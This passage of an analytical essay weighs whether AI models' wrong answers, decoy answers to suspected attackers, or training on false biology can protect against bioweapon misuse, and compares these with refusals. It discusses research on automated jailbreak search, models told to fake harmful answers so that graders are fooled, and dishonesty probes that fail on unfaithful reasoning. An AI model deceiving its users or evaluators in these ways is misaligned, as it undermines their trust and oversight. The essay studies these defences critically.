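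The hours needed to repair wrong instructions also depend on who repairs them. A graduate student might need a year for a repair that takes a world expert ten hours, or might never finish it. Researchers would have to test people at several skill levels, and even then the results wouldn't apply to an attacker who has no one to ask.

### Carrying out the instructions

Running a program or following a protocol settles most arguments about whether the steps work together. A critical failure prevents the product from being made, even if nobody thought to include that failure in a rubric. An unusual method gets credit if it works.

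For dangerous biology and chemistry, researchers have to use harmless substitutes, as Hong and colleagues did, and a model may be better or worse at the substitute than at the real task. The work is slow and expensive, which limits the number of attempts. An attempt can also fail because of the person rather than the instructions. If only 5% of people can carry out a procedure even from perfect instructions, a trial of those instructions might show no successes.

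Researchers can sometimes score a model's answers against existing measurements. In one test from its September report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 1,000 altered versions of the protein shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and asked how likely each was to assemble correctly. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs such shells, had unpublished data on which ones did. Only the predictions counted, so a fluent explanation couldn't raise the score. But the test covers one narrow skill, and Anthropic describes such tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

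For a related design task, Anthropic used to report only the best of a model's designs and now also reports the median. The best design matters if an attacker can test them all, and the median is a better guide if the attacker has to choose one without knowing which is good.

### Penalising confident errors

Ordinary partial credit, like most tests of models, scores a wrong step the same as "I don't know", though the two are very different for a user. Experts who tested Mythos 5 on chemistry reported that the only way to tell its sourced figures from its invented ones was to work them out independently.

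Suppose two answers each get 14 of 18 steps right. The first states the remaining four confidently but wrongly, while the second marks them as uncertain. Both have a partial score of 0.78. If each confident error loses three points, the first answer falls to two points out of 18, or 0.11, while the second stays at 0.78. This ranking makes sense for an attacker skilled enough to fill in four gaps, because the second answer shows him where they are. With more confident errors the score can drop below zero, which at least allows for an answer that hinders the attacker more than it helps.

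A penalised score still doesn't measure uplift, because the size of the penalty should depend on how far the error sets the user back. Three points may be far too many for a program that crashes at once and too few for a mistake that ruins six weeks of laboratory work. The score of 0.78 also doesn't mean that the honest answer is dangerous to everyone. A novice who can't fill the four gaps has no working procedure, just like a novice given wrong instructions, but he is less likely to waste a month finding that out.

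## Can wrong answers serve as a safeguard?

Every protocol in Anthropic's virus trial had at least two critical failures. A developer with results like these has to decide whether to count its model's mistakes as protection when it assesses the risk of release.

### Counting the mistakes

There is a good case for counting a model's wrong answers when assessing its danger. An attacker has to use the model as it is, so a developer that ignores its mistakes is assessing a better model than the one it has built. The developer may then deny help to thousands of legitimate biologists to prevent an attack that the model couldn't support. Hong and colleagues gave novices real models, mistakes included, and found no clear gain on the core tasks. An assessment of only the models' knowledge would have missed this.

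But mistakes are an odd kind of safeguard. The developer did not design them, does not know where most of them are, and is trying to remove them, since an error that ruins an attacker's experiment would also ruin a customer's. Improving the model for customers usually improves it for attackers too.

### How long the mistakes last

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting, gives a rough measure of progress. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study got 43.8% right. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, according to The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. They still got 39% to 45% wrong, but the questions are deliberately hard and models probably do better on routine ones. The improvement matters because an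 attacker whose experiment has failed would ask this kind of question.

The same article reports that in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that major models could "reliably generate" protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This seems to conflict with the critical failures that Anthropic's graders later found in every protocol. The two organisations may have set tasks of different difficulty or judged the protocols by different standards. A protocol that experts consider feasible may also fail when a novice tries it. But the finding makes it risky to assume that a model's written instructions won't work.

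Joe Torres of Active Site thinks newer models invent fewer plausible but wrong sequences than models less than a year older. In the six months Active Site took to publish its trial, developers released four leading models with better biological capabilities. A risk assessment that relies on measured errors can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

An attacker can also keep a failed plan and show it to a later model, so an error that would have delayed him for years now delays him only until a model appears that can find it. He has lost time, but he still has his notes, his equipment and any skill he picked up. Suppose the plan has four critical failures, and the later model has the same chance of repairing each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 50%, the model repairs all four 6% of the time. At 80% the figure is 41%, and at 95% it is 81%.

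Tools can catch mistakes sooner. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system in which AI agents write laboratory protocols, turn them into instructions for a two-armed robot and detect errors in the procedure. It grew cells about as well as people do by hand. In another study, a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA correctly in three validation experiments. Using a robot also removes some of the doubt Ruth had about whether the method or her own clumsiness had killed her plant. If a robot follows the instructions exactly and the experiment fails, the instructions are more likely to be the cause.

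Few attackers have such a robot, and Chan and colleagues still consider practical skill a substantial barrier. They recommend that future studies measure how well people recover from failure, separately from how well they plan or carry out the work. This would help show how long accidental errors can protect anyone, because an error that a user can find and correct only delays that user.

Whether wrong answers can serve as a safeguard also depends on whether the developer can restrict access later. If people can reach a model only through the company's own service, the company can treat the model's current errors as a safeguard, then restrict access when better tools make them easy to repair. It can't do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Copies will stay in use for years, and their owners can add tools and documents or train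 them further.

### Answering attackers with decoys

A developer could have its model answer suspected attackers with decoys, which are false answers that look like what the attackers asked for. Security specialists call this kind of trap a honeypot. These deliberate errors need not disappear as models improve, since more capable models write more convincing fakes.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence made up of four AI agents. One stalls with ambiguous replies, another gives answers that seem useful but don't help the attacker, a third studies the conversation for signs of how the attacker operates, and the fourth coordinates the others. People with harmless questions are supposed to get normal answers. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, each three to ten turns long. Compared with leading defences, HoneyTrap cut the attack success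 rate by an average of 68.77%. A score for how often it misled attackers rose by 118.11%, and a score for how much of their resources it used up rose by 149.16%.

These figures measure effort spent in a conversation, and most of the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Li and colleagues also designed many of the decoys to be generic or impossible to act on. An attacker who gets a vague reply may waste ten minutes rephrasing his question, but he won't spend six weeks in a laboratory trying to follow that reply. HoneyTrap may therefore work well against jailbreaks without causing much negative uplift.

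A decoy can also keep an attacker from realizing he has failed. After a refusal, he knows he has to try another prompt or model. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search against Qwen3-32B, a publicly available model, using 50 harmful requests. When they told the model to fake its answers, the search almost immediately produced text that a standard grader scored as harmful, so it had no signal that anything was wrong. Their dishonesty probe classified 96% of these answers as fake. When they gave the model ordinary safety instructions instead, it often refused, but the probe classified the answers it did give as honest, and so probably harmful.

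In this test, decoys protected better than refusals once the search had got past the model's instructions. Panfilov and colleagues warn that the advantage may be temporary, because attackers could start searching for useful answers instead of ones that merely look compliant. Decoys would probably last longest in biology and chemistry, because the usefulness of a laboratory protocol is hard to measure, while a program can easily be tested by running it.

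Decoys might still work even if everybody knew about them. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested a similar idea in computer security by planting fake weaknesses in software to distract AI agents that search code for real ones. In one experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen3.8-Flash was warned that the code might contain decoys. It still found 37.2% fewer real weaknesses than an agent given the same warning but code without decoys, and it used about 30% of its output on the fakes. An attacker who knows that some leads are false still has to work out which ones, and checking each of them takes effort.

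A developer could therefore make the policy less secretive by announcing that its model sometimes gives false answers to dangerous requests, and attackers might still lose time. But the warning also reduced the number of real weaknesses the agent found in code that contained no decoys. An honest biologist who had read the announcement would have a similar reason to doubt good answers. The comparison is loose, since the decoys were in code rather than in a model's replies, and the searcher was a single AI model.

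### Teaching a model false biology

Decoys depend on the developer recognising a harmful request. A developer could instead train the model on false information about dangerous subjects, so that even someone who removed its safeguards would get wrong answers. This would be especially useful for a model with published weights, which anyone can modify.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried using wrong answers as a safeguard after succeeding with a simpler method. They had filtered material related to biological threats out of the text used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models had little knowledge of these subjects and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The filtering remained effective when the researchers retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed.

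The researchers expected that false information would strengthen this resistance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite a large collection of biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, while the other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of the models' training.

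The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material when someone retrained them, but O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding them worked better than filtering alone. The filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge often rose. The models can't have learned correct facts from entirely false text, so the researchers suspect that the documents made them more familiar with biological language and better at guessing on simple tests. If so, the higher scores were misleading, because the models hadn't learned anything dangerous.

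They also suspect that rewriting documents one at a time produced scattered errors rather than a consistent false belief. Anthropic had earlier reported a successful demonstration of the general technique, so a more careful attempt might work. It would still have to create false beliefs that agree with one another and leave the rest of the model's knowledge of biology intact. Much of the science behind weapons also underlies vaccines and medicines, so the false beliefs would have to stop short of what those fields need.

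### Who receives the falsehoods

Because attackers are rare, most of the people that a detector for harmful requests flags may be innocent. Suppose a company receives a million questions about biology, 100 of them from attackers. Its detector catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one honest question in 200. The company then sends 95 deliberately wrong answers to attackers and about 5,000 to honest people, who make up 98% of the recipients.

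If the model refused to answer, the same detector would annoy 5,000 people, but they would know they had no answer and could look elsewhere. If it gave them decoys instead, they might act on false information about a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and the better the decoy, the less likely they would be to notice. People could be hurt, including those who live near an attacker and never used the model. Once users learned that this could happen, they would have reason to distrust correct answers on any sensitive subject, including safety advice.

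Decoys would also make it harder for outsiders to check the developer. Graders that accept decoys as real would overstate the model's danger. A developer caught with a model that gives real weapons advice could also claim that the advice was a decoy. The developer could keep a private record of its decoys and show it to trusted evaluators, but they would have to believe that the record was complete. Reading the model's internal activity may not reveal whether an answer was a decoy, either. Panfilov and colleagues' probes stopped giving a useful signal in models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing.

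Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should not encourage models to deceive, even though fake answers to harmful requests can frustrate jailbreaks. They worry that the dishonesty would spread to other subjects, because earlier research found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. But in their own tests, models that often faked answers to harmful requests were no more likely to lie on a separate test of honesty, which suggests that a model can have one habit without the other. These tests compared existing models, so they do not show what would happen if a developer deliberately trained a model to fake answers.

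In a further experiment, they trained QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to maths problems about harmful subjects while still solving harmless ones. The model kept its ability on harmless problems, but it often treated the harmful ones as ordinary maths and answered them correctly. The dishonesty spread too little here, which is also a failure for a safeguard because an attacker would sometimes get correct answers.

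A decoy gives up honesty to prevent harm, where a refusal would give up helpfulness. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that someone who judges actions by their consequences might accept a lie that prevents imminent harm, but they argue that trust should come first. A developer could avoid training the model to lie by having a separate program send the decoys. This would reduce the risk that dishonesty spreads through the model, but it would not help the 5,000 honest people.

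### Operation Merlin

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried a decoy of this kind on Iran. In early 2000 it sent a Russian nuclear engineer, code-named Merlin, to Vienna with plans for one component of a nuclear weapon. The Associated Press article *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial* reports that the plans were incomplete and contained dozens of hidden errors, meant to keep Iranian scientists working for years on a device that would never function. Nobody answered the door at Iran's mission, so Merlin left the plans in a mailbox. The Iranians never contacted him, but he testified that he and senior CIA officials considered the operation a success.

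The public learned of the operation from *State of War*, a 2006 book by New York Times reporter James Risen. Risen wrote that Merlin had tipped off the Iranians about the defects, and that they might have used the good information in the plans and ignored the rest, according to The Irish Times' *US agency accused of Iran gaffes on nuclear weapons*. He also wrote that the errors were so rudimentary that sophisticated Russian nuclear scientists could easily have fixed them, according to Dawn's *Book reveals botched plot* (2006). The CIA has strongly disputed that the operation helped Iran, according to The Columbian's *Imprisoned ex-CIA officer loses appeal of leak conviction*.

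More evidence emerged in 2015, when a court tried Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, for leaking the story to Risen. Sterling denied being the source, but the jury convicted him. Consortium News reports that, according to Merlin's testimony and CIA cables, Merlin had noticed that the drawings did not match the parts list, which might have made the Iranians doubt his cover story, but he had not spotted a flaw in the design itself. Merlin also called parts of Risen's book completely untrue. This weakens Risen's account, though the witnesses and the agency had reputations to protect.

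The most useful evidence is a test that the CIA ran before delivering the plans. A team of American experts looked for the flaws and found only about 25% of them. Courthouse News reports that an engineer who had worked on the plans cited this figure as proof that Iran's less experienced scientists could never have built a working weapon from them. But Wheeler, in *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling*, points to testimony that the same team built something workable from the plans within five months.

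The experts missed three-quarters of the flaws and still succeeded, perhaps because many of the flaws were not fatal or because the experts worked around some without noticing. An experienced baker can make good bread from a recipe with the wrong oven temperature if he never reads that line and uses his usual temperature. Counting the errors a recipient finds can therefore make a decoy look safer than it is.

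The test doesn't prove that the plans would have helped Iran either. American weapons experts might have built the component as quickly without them, but no second team tried to do so. Wheeler sees no reason to think the Iranians could have worked as fast. Iran never replied, and no evidence emerged at the trial that it used the plans, so nobody can say whether the operation set its scientists back, helped them or had no effect.

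Prosecutors argued in the *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015) that the operation was "meticulously conceived" and that the CIA had also used it against other countries. An appeals court later described the plans as "realistic but ultimately flawed" in *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (2017), but it was ruling on Sterling's convictions and did not test the design. The CIA did prepare carefully. Wheeler reports that scientists spent eight months developing and testing the flaws, and that the CIA took about three and a half years to prepare its first offer.

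A model could write a decoy in seconds, but nobody would test it on a team of experts first. Like the CIA, the model would need to include a lot of correct detail to make the decoy convincing. An expert would recognise the fake if most of this detail were removed, but one who can repair the errors may get something valuable if it is left in. The decoys would also be harder to keep secret. The CIA approached only a handful of governments and the story still got out within six years, while a popular chatbot would hand out decoys every day to people who could compare and publish them.

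### Compared with refusing

Unlike a wrong answer, a refusal gives an attacker nothing to correct. Suppose a decoy delays each attacker who believes it by 30 days and saves 60 days for each one who can fix it. If one attacker in five can fix it and the rest believe it, the decoy delays attackers by 12 days on average, while a refusal has no effect. The decoy is better on this measure, but the attackers it helps are the most capable ones. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the 60 days they save matter more than the time the others lose.

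Refusals can fail too, because jailbreaks can get past them and a refused attacker may try another company's model. But refusals don depend on the attacker missing an error, so he can't undo their effect by becoming more skilled or buying better tools. Filtering dangerous material out of the training text has the same advantage, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Someone who already has that passage gains less from the model, because he could read it himself.

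A developer whose model refuses dangerous requests also keeps whatever protection accidental errors provide. If a jailbreak succeeds, the answer will still contain the model's usual mistakes, and perhaps a few more caused by the jailbreak. The developer can also keep some of the secrecy that makes decoys attractive, because an attacker who receives a refusal learns that the system detected his request, but not whether anyone is investigating his account.
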